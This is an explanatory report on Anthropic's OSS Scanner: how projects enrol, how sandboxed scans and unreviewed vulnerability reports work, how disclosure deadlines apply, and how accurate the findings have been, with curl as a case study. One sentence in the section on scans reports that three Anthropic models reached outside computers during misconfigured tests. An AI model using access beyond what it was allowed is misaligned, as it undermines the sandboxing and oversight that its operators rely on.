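The ledger reveals more about the finding at each stage of disclosure. Before the maintainers hear of the flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has sent them the report, the ledger adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It adds the project's name and the type of bug when the disclosure window closes. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens that window for future reports.

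At that point the finding gets its own page, where a reader can download the original document, known as the preimage. To check the commitment, the reader runs the document through any SHA-3-512 tool and compares the result with the hash in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic has not altered the document since it computed the hash. If a firm later changes the finding's severity rating, the page shows both the new rating and the original one in the document.

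The hash proves that Anthropic knew of a flaw only from the date the hash first appeared in public. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. The hash can appear long after that date, since Garrity noted in late August that the ledger had received only two bulk updates since its launch in May. To establish that Anthropic knew of a flaw in June, a reader therefore needs a copy of the ledger from June. The hash also can't show that the flaw is real. Anthropic does not mention which model found the flaw when it describes the sealed document, so the libass maintainers could not learn from a matching hash whether their bug came from Mythos.

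Anthropic started the ledger with 1,611 entries. By 2 November it had 7,349, which is more than the number of reported findings because Anthropic marks duplicate and withdrawn entries instead of removing them. An entry can count as withdrawn just because Anthropic edited the finding's details, since the edited document has a new hash and gets a new entry. VulnCheck's count of 419 withdrawn entries is therefore not a count of false findings.

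About four fifths of the candidates have no entry in the ledger. Outsiders can use the ledger to hold Anthropic accountable for the findings it chose to report, but not to examine the backlog.

### Direct reports before OSS Scanner

Some maintainers asked for findings without waiting for the firms to review them, and by 22 May Anthropic had sent them 1,129. It warned on the dashboard that these might include false positives. These 1,129 findings made up 71% of all those Anthropic had reported, more than four months before OSS Scanner existed.

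These findings were also less serious overall. Mythos Preview rated 175 of them, or about 16%, as high or critical, compared with 27% of all its candidates. This is consistent with the firms taking the most serious findings first and some projects asking for all the rest, which would be mostly medium and low.

By the time OSS Scanner launched in October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 direct reports, about four fifths of its total. The new service added an application process and regular scans, so maintainers no longer had to arrange direct reports privately with Anthropic. It also let Anthropic deliver findings that its reviewers might not have reached for years.

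The October correction revealed a weakness in the direct reports. The dashboard's count of them had dropped to 3,225 by 2 November, and Anthropic lists it among the totals that fell because of duplicates and withdrawals. Sending findings without outside review had saved the firms time, but it had also let repeated findings through. Someone has to read two reports to know that they describe the same bug, which is normally part of the outside review.

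Anthropic has also changed how it describes these reports. In May, the dashboard's label read "at their request", and the text gave maintainers' requests as the only reason for sending unreviewed findings. The November label omits those words, and the text now says direct disclosure "also happens" when maintainers ask for it. This implies that there are other cases, but Anthropic does not explain what they are.

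OSS Scanner's reports fit the dashboard's definition of a direct report, but the dashboard never mentions OSS Scanner. Anthropic does not say whether it counts the service's reports or includes its scan results among the candidates. It is therefore unclear how many, if any, of October's 8,527 new candidates came from newly enrolled projects. The 3,225 direct reports come from older arrangements and possibly also from OSS Scanner, in unknown proportions.

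## How a project joins, is scanned and receives reports

A maintainer applies to OSS Scanner by adding a folder to a GitHub repository that Anthropic runs. If Anthropic accepts the project, it scans the code, emails a first bundle of reports and runs further scans until the project leaves.

### Which projects qualify

Anthropic takes its main criterion from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that compiles each project with tools that detect memory errors and then runs fuzzers on it continuously. Google opened the service to open-source projects after fuzzing found thousands of vulnerabilities and stability bugs in parts of the Chrome browser, according to the project description in ecosyste.ms' *OSS-Fuzz*.

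In its FAQ, Anthropic quotes OSS-Fuzz's rule that projects must be established and have "a critical impact on infrastructure and user security". Each decision is based on how exposed the software is to remote attacks and how many users and other projects depend on it. libass, the subtitle library, would do well on both.

Anthropic also looks at a project's age, licence and usage figures, how often it changes, and how many people have starred or forked it on GitHub. It considers how critical the project is to security and in which sectors, and encourages maintainers to explain this in a short sentence if it isn't obvious. This should help little-known libraries that many products contain.

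Another factor is the criticality score of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines signals such as a project's age, its recent activity, its number of contributors and the number of projects that depend on it. In the original formula, a signal with value S and threshold T contributes

log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T))

multiplied by a weight, and the sum is divided by the total of the weights. The logarithms keep giant projects from dwarfing all others. For dependent projects the threshold is 500,000, so a library with 500 dependents gets 0.47 on that signal and one with 50,000 gets 0.82.

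Contributors carry as much weight as dependents, with a threshold of 5,000. A library with three contributors scores only 0.16 on that signal, however many products rely on it, while one with 300 scores 0.67. This is a questionable measure of importance, but it has some use for OSS Scanner because a larger team is more likely to have time for unchecked reports.

Besides brand-new projects, Anthropic usually excludes forks, which are copies of a project that other people develop separately. Otherwise, it would scan much of the same code repeatedly and report the same flaw to several teams. It makes an exception for forks that are distinct from the original and qualify on their own. For example, LibreSSL, which split from the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014 and has since diverged from it, might qualify.

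Anthropic sees "little downside" for eligible projects in signing up, though it aims the service at teams that already keep up with verified serious reports. Cornelißen objects that this helps the projects that need it least. But a team of two volunteers needs someone to check findings and write fixes, and getting findings faster doesn't provide that.

### Enrolling a project

Maintainers apply by opening a pull request, a proposed change to a repository that its owner can accept or reject. The pull request adds a folder with the project's name to Anthropic's repository. The folder contains a settings file, `project.yaml`, with the web address of the project's code and a contact address for the reports. The maintainers must also supply a Dockerfile. According to *Anthropic lanza OSS Scanner* (Blanco, 2026), they pay nothing because the Defender Advantage Fund, which dates from August, covers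 the cost.

A Dockerfile is a list of instructions for setting up a container, the same kind of closed-off environment that Carlini and colleagues used in their tests. For libass, the Dockerfile would start from a basic Linux system, install the libraries that libass needs to read fonts and arrange letters, and then compile libass. Anyone who follows the instructions gets a working copy without needing to know how the project is put together.

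The scanner needs that working copy to test suspected vulnerabilities. A model can read source code without compiling it, but it has to run libass on a malformed subtitle file to confirm that the file makes libass read outside its memory. The Dockerfile has to install everything in advance because the scan has no internet access.

A careless Dockerfile can therefore weaken the scan. For example, libheif, a library for the image format that iPhones use, can be compiled with or without support for several compression methods. If the maintainers leave one out of the build, the scanner can still read its code but has no compiled version to test. Dockerfiles also normally describe Linux systems, so code that runs only on macOS or Windows may be hard to test.

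OSS-Fuzz also requires projects to supply fuzz targets, small programs that pass the fuzzer's inputs to a chosen part of the code. Somebody has to decide which parts to test and write a target for each. Cornelißen's list of requirements for OSS Scanner doesn't include fuzz targets, so joining is easier and the service is practical for software that is awkward to fuzz. A language model can read a shell script much as it reads C, and one of the first projects to join was nvm, a shell script for switching between versions of the JavaScript system Node.js.

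Before accepting a project, Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant is one of the project's core maintainers. Otherwise an impostor could enrol someone else's project and receive a list of its unfixed flaws. The check cannot establish that a core maintainer is trustworthy, so it would pass someone like the maintainer of xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, who planted a backdoor in it after spending about two years earning the project's trust. A programmer discovered the backdoor in 2024.

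Anthropic's repository had received 116 pull requests by 9 October, the day after the launch. On 10 October it contained nine projects:

| Project | What it does |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin Core | Runs computers on the Bitcoin network |
| Botan | Encryption library |
| Homebrew | Installs software on macOS and Linux |
| libheif | Reads and writes images in the HEIF format |
| NestJS | Framework for building web servers |
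| NSS | Encryption library that Firefox uses |
| Nuclei | Checks systems for known vulnerabilities |
| nvm | Switches between versions of Node.js |
| ZMap | Scans the internet for reachable machines |

Nine out of 116 is not an acceptance rate, because Anthropic had had only two days to check applications by hand and some of the pull requests may have been duplicates or corrections. The list shows that the service covers much more than file-parsing libraries.

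At least two of the nine teams have dealt with Anthropic's findings elsewhere. Anthropic's dashboard includes a flaw in Botan that let an attacker bypass certificate checks. It also includes one in NSS, where a buffer had room for 22 extensions to the protocol that secures web connections, and the 23rd overflowed it. OpenSSL, wolfSSL and curl, whose developers Anthropic quotes on the quality of its reports, were not on the list on 10 October.

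Because the repository is public, anyone can see which projects receive unreviewed reports and find their contact addresses in `project.yaml`. An attacker who wants a project's unfixed flaws can learn which mailbox to break into. A project can reduce this risk by using a dedicated security mailbox with a strong login and few users, though Anthropic may prefer a named person it can verify.

### What happens during a scan

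Anthropic runs the scans in hardened sandboxes, which isolate the code and the model from other systems. The sandboxes have no internet access, which prevents a model from accessing outside computers, as three of Anthropic's models did in misconfigured tests the company disclosed in July. This restriction also prevents malicious code in a scanned project from sending data out.

Some software is harder to test offline. Homebrew mainly downloads programs, so to test how it handles a malicious download, the scanner would need a stand-in for the download server inside the sandbox. A web application that relies on an outside login service has the same problem. The model can still reason about such code but can't test its conclusions.

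Agents, meaning copies of a model that work through a task on their own, cross-check the findings before Anthropic sends them. Anthropic has not published how these agents confirm a finding or when they reject one. It also has not published how many agents search a project, what instructions they receive or which model handles each step. It has described its April tests of Mythos Preview and the stages of Claude Security in some detail, but OSS Scanner may work differently.

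Maintainers may receive new reports about code that nobody has changed in years, because repeat scans also look for flaws that earlier scans missed. A language model does not examine a program the same way each time, and a newer model may find a flaw that an older one did not.

Pogorelec reports that the interval between scans depends on factors including demand for the service and how widely the project is used. Anthropic doesn't promise a fixed schedule. If a developer introduces a flaw the day after a scan, it could reach users before the next one. OSS-Fuzz runs continuously, so it is better suited to catching the flaw early if the flaw causes a crash and a fuzz target reaches it. A project that qualifies for both services has good reason to use both.

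### How maintainers guide the scanner

Pogorelec reports that maintainers can define the scan's scope, name the inputs an attacker might control, set their own severity rules and describe the patch style they prefer. On the reviewed route, the outside firms correct Claude's severity ratings. OSS Scanner doesn't use these firms, so maintainers' guidance has to prevent some of the rating errors in advance.

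An invented example shows the intended effect. TrailReader is a fictional library that hiking apps use to read route files. Its maintainers give this guidance:

- Test the code that reads routes and ignore the test programs.
- Treat route files as hostile, because hikers download them from strangers. Trust the settings file, because only the phone's owner can change it.
- Rate any write outside the program's memory as high. Rate a simple crash as low, because the app restarts by itself.
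- Change as few lines as possible in a patch and add a test.

The scanner finds four bugs, and the guidance changes what it does with three of them.

| Bug in the fictional TrailReader | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| An overlong route name makes the library write outside its memory | High | High |
| A route with no points crashes the app | Medium | Low |
| An overlong folder name in the settings file overflows a buffer | High | Not reported, since the input is trusted |
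| A test program crashes on a malformed route | Low | Not reported, since it is out of scope |

The maintainers receive two reports instead of four and know which to open first. The guidance also leads the model to write a patch for the first bug that a maintainer can review in minutes. The patch adds a check on the name's length and a test with an overlong name. Without the guidance, the model might rewrite all the code that handles names.

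Guidance can also hide a real vulnerability. Suppose one hiking app lets its users share settings through a link. The settings file can then come from a stranger, so the third bug becomes serious. But TrailReader's maintainers have told the scanner to trust that file, and they may not know the app exists. Telling the scanner to ignore an input is therefore riskier than telling it to rate bugs from that input lower, which would still leave a report to find later.

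The Apache Software Foundation has tried something similar, using its own access to Mythos 5. Over three days in August it scanned 230 repositories, many of them after the projects had prepared threat models, and passed the results to the projects. Besides the saving of about a fifth on each scan, the foundation found that reviewed threat models kept out-of-scope findings from reaching maintainers. Apache had its own security staff to run the scans and sort the results, so a small project that writes a few lines of guidance for OSS Scanner may see less benefit.

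The scanner may also fail to follow the guidance. Anthropic concedes that reports can exaggerate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions. If the TrailReader team still received a report on the settings file, someone would have to notice that it contradicted the guidance.

### What arrives by email

The bundle of reports that follows the first scan can be large. Cornelißen quotes Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, who mentions 74 reports from Anthropic. If a developer needed half an hour to check each one, all 74 would take 37 hours, or about a working week, not counting fixes. Anthropic sets no publication deadline for unreviewed findings, so maintainers can spread this work out.

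Each report contains a reproducer as well as an explanation. Blanco, citing the news site SiliconANGLE, describes the reproducer as self-contained, so a maintainer should not have to assemble missing files or guess the settings. For a web framework like NestJS, it might be a small server and the request that breaks it. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says an engineer can verify a report right away if it includes a real exploit.

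A working reproducer shows that the program misbehaves on a certain input, but not that an attacker could supply that input. In the invented example, a reproducer for the settings-file bug would crash TrailReader every time, even though the maintainers don't consider that bug a vulnerability. They have to read the explanation to find out what the attacker is supposed to control.

Where possible, the report also identifies the commit (a recorded change to the code) that introduced the flaw. The usual way to find it is bisection, which starts with an old version on which the reproducer doesn't trigger the flaw and a newer one on which it does. The search tests the version halfway between them. If the flaw is present there, it was introduced in the earlier half of the history, and if not, in the later half. Each test halves the number of commits left to search, so a history of 1,000 commits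 takes about ten tests and one of a million takes about 20.

If bisection identifies the right commit, the maintainers can work out which releases contain the flaw and which older versions need a fix. They can also ask the person who made the change what it was for, which helps them avoid undoing something useful when they patch it. They need the range of affected versions for an advisory, and bisection saves them from testing each release by hand.

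Bisection needs a reliable reproducer and old versions that still compile, so it can fail if, for example, a Dockerfile written for today's code can't build a version from 2015. It can also mislead, because the commit it finds may only have exposed an older mistake. If libass had always measured a line of text incorrectly, but this only mattered once a later change allowed longer lines in subtitle files, bisection would point to that change rather than to the older code that needs fixing.

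Some reports end with a candidate patch. Anthropic warns in its terms for the service, which Cornelißen quotes, that patches may be "incomplete" or may "impair or break functionality". As a quick first test, maintainers can apply the patch and check that the reproducer no longer works. A patch that fixes only the symptom can pass this test, so they also need to run the project's own tests and try variations of the input. A patch they reject can still be useful if it shows them which code the model treated as the source of the problem.

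### Pausing and leaving

A maintainer can pause the reports by adding the line `disabled: true` to `project.yaml`, or withdraw the project by deleting its folder. Both changes go through a pull request, like the application. The project then again receives only findings that outside reviewers have confirmed. Anthropic can also remove a project at any time.

Pausing lets a team finish one bundle before the next arrives, or complete a major release without interruption. But the reports already in the mailbox still describe unfixed flaws. The repository is public, so outsiders can see that a project has paused, and an attacker might guess that its maintainers have fallen behind, although they could just as well be on holiday.

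Maintainers who want fewer or better reports can often adjust their guidance instead of pausing. If most of a bundle concerns code they consider unimportant, they can narrow the scope to remove those reports and keep the rest. Anthropic's FAQ page also has entries on attribution (who gets credit for a discovery) and feedback on individual findings. If the maintainers publish a security advisory, the credit usually appears there.

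## Deadlines, secrecy and data terms for unreviewed findings

Anthropic sets no date for publishing OSS Scanner reports, so enrolled maintainers can leave them unread for as long as they like. Reports sent through the reviewed route do have a publication date, which will come much sooner from January 2027.

### Why disclosure has deadlines

A deadline limits how long a flaw can stay secret under coordinated disclosure. Without one, a software maker can acknowledge a report but never fix the flaw, leaving users exposed without their knowledge. Companies once did this often enough that some researchers published flaws without warning them first. Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for unknown flaws in widely used software since 2014, helped make a 90-day deadline a common compromise.

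Maintainers gain time to write a patch, test it and prepare a release before the details are public. The finder can put pressure on a project that doesn't answer, and can eventually publish the work and take credit for it. If the project never produces a patch, its users at least learn of the danger. Users of a video player with the libass flaw, for example, could stop opening subtitle files from strangers.

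Publishing a vulnerability also informs attackers, so a deadline does harm if it expires before the patch is ready. It works best when maintainers believe it will be enforced and finish the patch in time. In June 2026, about three weeks after the disclosure dashboard opened, VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not published by the 90-day deadline, and expected another 168 to reach the deadline within a month. Anthropic may have granted extensions for the ten, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or missed the deadline.

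### The rule for OSS Scanner

An unvalidated finding from OSS Scanner carries no 90-day deadline. If Anthropic later validates it through its existing disclosure process, a 90-day period may begin when Anthropic tells the maintainers, Pogorelec reports. Time since the original email doesn't count. Cornelißen describes the same rule without the "may", so it is unclear whether validation always starts the 90-day period.

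A deadline for unchecked reports would be hard to defend. Anthropic would be threatening to publish claims that might be false, and maintainers would have to triage them on its schedule. A team that received 74 reports in one bundle would have to settle nearly six a week to finish within 90 days. Even Cornelißen, who criticises much else about the service, thinks such a deadline would be unfair.

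Many findings may never get a deadline. The outside firms have a long backlog and start with the most serious candidates. They might eventually get to a serious finding from OSS Scanner, but one of medium or low severity could wait for years. It is also unclear how much time the firms would spend on findings that maintainers already have.

### Shorter deadlines from 2027

The reviewed route keeps its 90-day deadline for vulnerabilities reported before 1 January 2027. For later reports, Anthropic has set these targets:

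| Situation | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | Share details publicly after 30 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner |
| Any other severity | Share details publicly after 45 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner |
| Attackers are already exploiting the flaw | Allow 7 days for a patch or a temporary protection, and possibly 7 more if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for time |
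| The maintainer is making progress as the deadline approaches | Possibly grant 14 more days on request |
| The maintainer has not replied within 15 days | Bring in an external vulnerability coordinator, and publish when the period ends |
| A patch is available | Usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details |

Anthropic can depart from these targets, for instance when a flaw is exceptionally complex to fix. If the same mistake affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer information and support before the finding becomes public.

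Severity now affects how much time a project gets. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a rating, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's, so a downgrade from high to medium should add 15 days. Such downgrades could be common, since maintainers have rated many findings lower than Claude did. A flaw with credible evidence of attacks gets the 7-day target whatever its rating.

The 30-day wait after a patch gives users time to install it before attackers can read a full explanation of the flaw. But an open-source patch is public, so anyone can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Because Mythos can quickly turn a public flaw into an exploit, withholding the explanation does little to slow an attacker with a comparable model, though it still hinders attackers with less capable models.

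A month may be enough for a team that starts work immediately. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that high- and critical-severity bugs took about two weeks to fix on average. That average can include only fixed bugs, which at the time were 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had disclosed at those severities. Many of the others were still early in their 90-day window, so the low number doesn't prove that maintainers were too slow. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down even with 90 days to work in.

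The revised policy does not mention OSS Scanner, so it is unclear whether the shorter limits will apply to the service. The policy describes Anthropic's reports as "generally" confirmed by a human researcher, although most of the findings Anthropic had reported by 2 November had gone out without outside review. A finding that Anthropic validates in 2027 might get the 90 days that Pogorelec and Cornelißen described in October 2026, or the new 30 or 45. It is even less clear which limit would apply to a finding that Anthropic emails in December and validates in February, because the new limits depend on when Anthropic reported the flaw and it would have contacted the maintainers twice.

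### One flaw on two routes

Suppose the libass maintainers first hear of a high-severity flaw on 1 February 2027 and don't release a patch. For the OSS Scanner route, suppose also that an outside firm confirms the flaw four months later. The table shows what happens.

| Date in 2027 | Reviewed route | OSS Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Anthropic sends a confirmed report and the 30 days begin | Anthropic emails an unreviewed report with no deadline |
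| 16 February | If nobody has replied, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator | No change |
| 3 March | The 30 days end and Anthropic publishes, unless it has granted an extension | No change |
| 17 March | A 14-day extension would end | No change |
| 1 June | The flaw is already public | A firm has confirmed the flaw, and Anthropic tells the maintainers |
| 1 July | | The period ends if the new 30-day limit applies |
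| 30 August | | The period ends if the 90-day limit applies |

On the OSS Scanner route, the maintainers could have 210 days before publication, compared with 30 on the reviewed route. If no firm ever confirmed the flaw, the maintainers would have no deadline.

The routes differ less if the maintainers act quickly. If they release a patch on 15 February, after the average two weeks, users can install it that day whichever route the report took. On the reviewed route, Anthropic would normally hold back the full technical details until 17 March. If the maintainers needed the extension and released their patch on 17 March, Anthropic would normally publish the details on 16 April.

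Attacks would shorten the reviewed schedule. If Anthropic knew on 1 February that attackers were using the flaw, its target would be 8 February, or 15 February with the extra week.

The comparison also favours the reviewed route because it starts when the maintainers get the report, which leaves out the time spent on review. If a model found a flaw in October 2026, a firm might not confirm it until late January. OSS Scanner could have sent the finding in October, and a team that fixed the flaw in two weeks would have released the patch well before the reviewed report arrived. An attentive team can therefore protect its users sooner through OSS Scanner, but a team that falls behind may leave them exposed for longer because nobody outside the project sets a deadline.

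### What can happen before a fix

Without a fixed deadline for every report, maintainers can more easily choose how and when to fix flaws. They might combine several repairs in one release, or redesign a faulty part of the program instead of patching it line by line. They can also put off work on a report about a rarely used feature while they deal with a flaw that affects everyone.

Cornelißen objects that a real finding in a backlog of unreviewed reports has no deadline, and that nobody follows up on it. The report stays in the project's mailbox and Anthropic's database, and the software's users don't know about it.

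Others are searching the same code. Metabase (2026), which makes an open-source data-analysis product, describes businesses that scan repositories in bulk with AI and send out every finding with an advertisement for their service. Metabase puts their number at about 1,000, though it seems to mean this more as a complaint than as an actual count. It also says that scanning non-commercial projects is less lucrative, so a volunteer library like libass may attract fewer of these businesses.

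Maintainers had already patched some of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is firmer evidence that different people find the same flaws. In those cases the duplication only wasted effort. But an attacker who found the same flaw would have no reason to tell the maintainers, who might not learn of it until the attacks began.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 show what can happen when word of a flaw gets out early. PHP runs about 70% of websites whose server-side programming language is known. On 21 October the project released fixes for two critical flaws that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, according to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026). Researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI's and Google's models (TNW, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026), so the leaked findings were not from Mythos.

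Word of the PHP flaws leaked before the fixes were out. Many people feared that attackers using AI would outpace the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

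OSS Scanner creates many secrets of this kind, most of them about software far less widely used than PHP. Several people may know about each one, and the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more chances there are for a leak. A deadline can reduce that risk by getting the flaw fixed sooner.

One of the PHP flaws also shows why short deadlines are difficult. Follow-up work from a security audit in 2024 had found early signs of the underlying problem. OpenSSF reports that a safe fix required deep expertise and difficult choices about compatibility, reliability and third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, acknowledged a shortage of resources and weaknesses in its decision-making. A deadline might have prompted earlier decisions, but 30 days could have been too short for a safe fix. Anthropic's exception for complex fixes is meant for such cases, though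 Anthropic decides when to use it.

Neither route sets a deadline for the software distributors and operators who must adopt a fix after its release. OpenSSF points out that the people who write a fix generally don't control the systems that need it.

### Confidentiality and data terms

OSS Scanner has its own agreement with maintainers. According to Cornelißen's summary, the reports are Anthropic's confidential material, and maintainers must keep them secret until they have fixed the flaw. This protects users during the repair. But taken literally, the secrecy never ends if maintainers decide not to fix a real bug, or if a report is wrong and there is nothing to fix.

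The same clause could make it harder to coordinate a release. Projects often warn important users privately before publishing a serious fix, so that everyone can update at about the same time. If the libass maintainers wanted to warn VLC's developers, for example, they would need to know whether the agreement allows it, preferably before an urgent report arrives.

Maintainers are also responsible for checking every report and patch before they change anything. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a report and limits its total liability to $1,000, so a project can expect little compensation if it installs a bad patch or if a leaked report leads to an attack. Maintainers will be familiar with this arrangement because open-source licences usually disclaim liability to users too.

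Each report exists in at least two places, the project's mailbox and Anthropic's database. Ordinary email can also leave readable copies on the mail server and recipients' devices.

Anthropic's public ledger reveals much less. Anthropic lists a finding's CVE or GHSA number only after the disclosure window has closed and the issuing body has published its record. For an unreviewed finding with no deadline, that window has no fixed closing date. If Anthropic enters such findings in the ledger, an unfixed one could remain there indefinitely without the project's name. Neither attackers nor users would learn anything useful from the entry.

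The Register reported on 9 October 2026 that Anthropic's consumer terms apply to OSS Scanner, and that under them Anthropic may train its models on inputs and outputs. For most projects, the outputs are more sensitive than the source code, which anyone can already download and train on, because the outputs describe unfixed flaws and how to trigger them.

A model trained on such a report might later help someone else find the flaw. The risk from a single report is probably small, because a model seldom reproduces a document that appears only once in its training data, and a newer model might find the flaw even without the report. The risk is also smaller if the maintainers fix the flaw before the new model comes out, but they have no deadline for doing so.

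If maintainers' feedback on findings counts as an input, Anthropic could use it to teach later models to tell real reports from those based on a misunderstanding of the project. Maintainers would also be supplying, for free, judgements that are expensive to get from the outside firms. Future reports might improve, but a project that objects to this use should settle the terms before it enrols.

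## How accurate the unreviewed reports are

Maintainers were receiving AI-written security reports long before OSS Scanner, and the early ones mostly wasted their time. One example comes from curl, a command-line tool and library for transferring data over the internet. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that about 20% of the security reports the project had received that year were "AI slop", meaning language model output that the sender had not properly checked. Only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities.

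One of Stenberg's examples is a supposed buffer overflow in a curl test server that ordinary users never run. Other bad reports seemed to come from people, although Stenberg often suspected that they had used AI too. curl had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine findings since 2019, so senders had little to lose by trying.

The reports then improved quickly. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl closed its bounty and, from about March 2026, faced "high quality chaos" instead of slop. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who calls the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling". Anthropic credits better models, and its launch post links to Stenberg's complaint as an example of the earlier reports. Better models are probably the main reason, but curl had also stopped paying for reports, which removed one motive for sending bad ones.

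### Anthropic's test before launch

Before launching OSS Scanner, Anthropic had penetration testers check 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. The findings came from 48 projects. Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for coordinated disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

The accuracy rate depends on what happens to the 11 duplicates.

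| Treatment of duplicates | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as real | 96 of 97 | 99.0% |
| Count them as failures | 85 of 97 | 87.6% |
| Leave them out | 85 of 86 | 98.8% |

Anthropic expects the service to be over 90% accurate. The test results meet that expectation if duplicates count as real, as they do in the 94.2% rate for the reviewed route, and fall just short if duplicates count as failures. A duplicate shows that the model understood the code, but the maintainer still has to read the report and recognise the bug, and learns nothing new from it.

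One invalid finding in 97 is also too few to pin down the error rate. If the 97 were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of invalid findings would run from 0.03% to 5.6%. The upper end is the rate p at which a sample of 97 would contain at most one invalid finding only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^97 + 97p(1 − p)^96 = 0.025

The solution is p ≈ 0.056. A project that received 1,000 such reports could therefore expect anywhere from almost none to about 56 invalid ones. This range may be too narrow, because the sample had about two findings per project, and one mistake by the model about how a project works can make both wrong.

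The 5.6% rate in the new test is still well below the rate for earlier findings. By May, reviewers had rejected 9.4% of the 1,752 high- or critical-rated findings they had checked, based on figures in eWeek. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The scanner may make fewer mistakes than Mythos Preview did in the spring, or Anthropic may have tested it on easier projects.

The test has other limits that the interval doesn't capture. The scanner itself had rated all 97 findings as serious, but enrolled projects also receive findings rated medium and low. Anthropic may have changed the scanner since the test. Anthropic's own reviewers judged the findings by Anthropic's criteria. They could confirm that a bug was real and looked exploitable, but the project's maintainers might still have decided that it wasn't a vulnerability.

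The three totals also don't show how many findings deserved their high or critical rating. In May, reviewers had lowered many such ratings. A report rated critical counts as a success even if the bug turns out to be minor, but a maintainer who dropped other work to deal with it has reason to complain.

### What early recipients said

Some projects had received Anthropic's reports before the launch, and their developers were mostly pleased. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said that 72 of 74 reports (97.3%) were valid. Five of them led to CVE numbers.

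"Valid" evidently covers many bugs that did not lead to a published vulnerability. If each CVE covers one finding, wolfSSL assigned CVEs to about 7% of the reports. Some of the others may have been waiting for one, and projects can fix a security flaw without requesting a CVE.

Arapov said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He included "raw model output", so his praise covers the kind of report OSS Scanner sends. But he didn't count the good and bad reports, and OpenSSL has paid engineers who can judge a report quickly.

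Anthropic chose whom to quote when it announced the service, and was unlikely to quote a project that had a bad experience. The quotes are good evidence that the reports can be very accurate, but they don't show how often. The quotes also predate the service, so the reports they describe may have come from a different setup.

The Apache Software Foundation, which ran its Mythos 5 scans outside OSS Scanner, likewise reported few false positives. It also reported critical vulnerabilities, using Project Glasswing's scanning software without customisation. However, its scans used threat models, which reduced the guesswork.

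### Real bugs outside the threat model

Maintainers can also reject a technically correct report because the bug falls outside their threat model. *not a security issue* (2026) describes several of these exclusions, drawing on about 500 repositories with some kind of threat model file.

Chrome's developers, for example, exclude attacks by someone who is at the computer and can already run programs as its user, because the browser can't defend itself against the operating system it runs on. Many other projects have copied this exclusion. The developers of Django, a framework for building websites, give worked examples of reports they consider invalid. In most of them, the reporter passes unchecked input directly to one of Django's internal functions and reports the function as vulnerable. The bug is reproducible, but an attacker could exploit it only if a website's developer had used Django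 wrongly.

Language models are prone to this mistake because they can call any function they find in the source code. The resulting reproducer works even if no real program would make the same call.

Anthropic warns that OSS Scanner's reports can be wrong about a project's assumptions and can exaggerate severity, as many of its earlier ratings did. Django asks reporters to leave out severity assessments and "lengthy background sections".

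### Two earlier findings in curl

curl is the best test of OSS Scanner so far, because Stenberg has published what happened to every vulnerability it claimed. The project had already had two very different experiences with Anthropic's models.

Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos in the spring of 2026, but the access was delayed. Someone who already had it eventually scanned about 178,000 lines of code for him, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not label as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

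Stenberg announced the single vulnerability on 11 May. The announcement prompted a wave of research by others, according to Aisle (2026), and a later curl release fixed 18 CVEs, more than any release before it. Aisle found six of them, including the oldest security flaw anyone had reported in curl. Aisle sells its own scanner and has an interest in the comparison, but the number of CVEs is public. The Mythos scan evidently missed many flaws. Accuracy rates like those in the pre-launch test don't account for missed flaws, since they cover only what a scanner reports.

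In the autumn, Anthropic reported a far more serious flaw in curl. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. An attacker who can control what the program stores there next may be able to make it run their own code. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, called the flaw one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time and described the report and its reproducer as "awesome". The reproducer was a complete Docker image that anyone could run to see the flaw occur.

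curl rated the flaw high. It had published only two other vulnerabilities with that rating since 2021, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and it brought its next release forward by a few weeks to fix this one. The finding is also why curl joined OSS Scanner. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, explained that after such a report he thought the new service could be useful.

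### curl's 45 reports

Max Dymond, one of curl's maintainers, applied in late October, and Anthropic quickly accepted the project. The first results came on 5 November in an automated email with 45 security vulnerabilities in curl listed in the subject line. The scanner had rated one medium and 44 low, and had also found 23 bugs that it classed as ordinary. Stenberg describes these events in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

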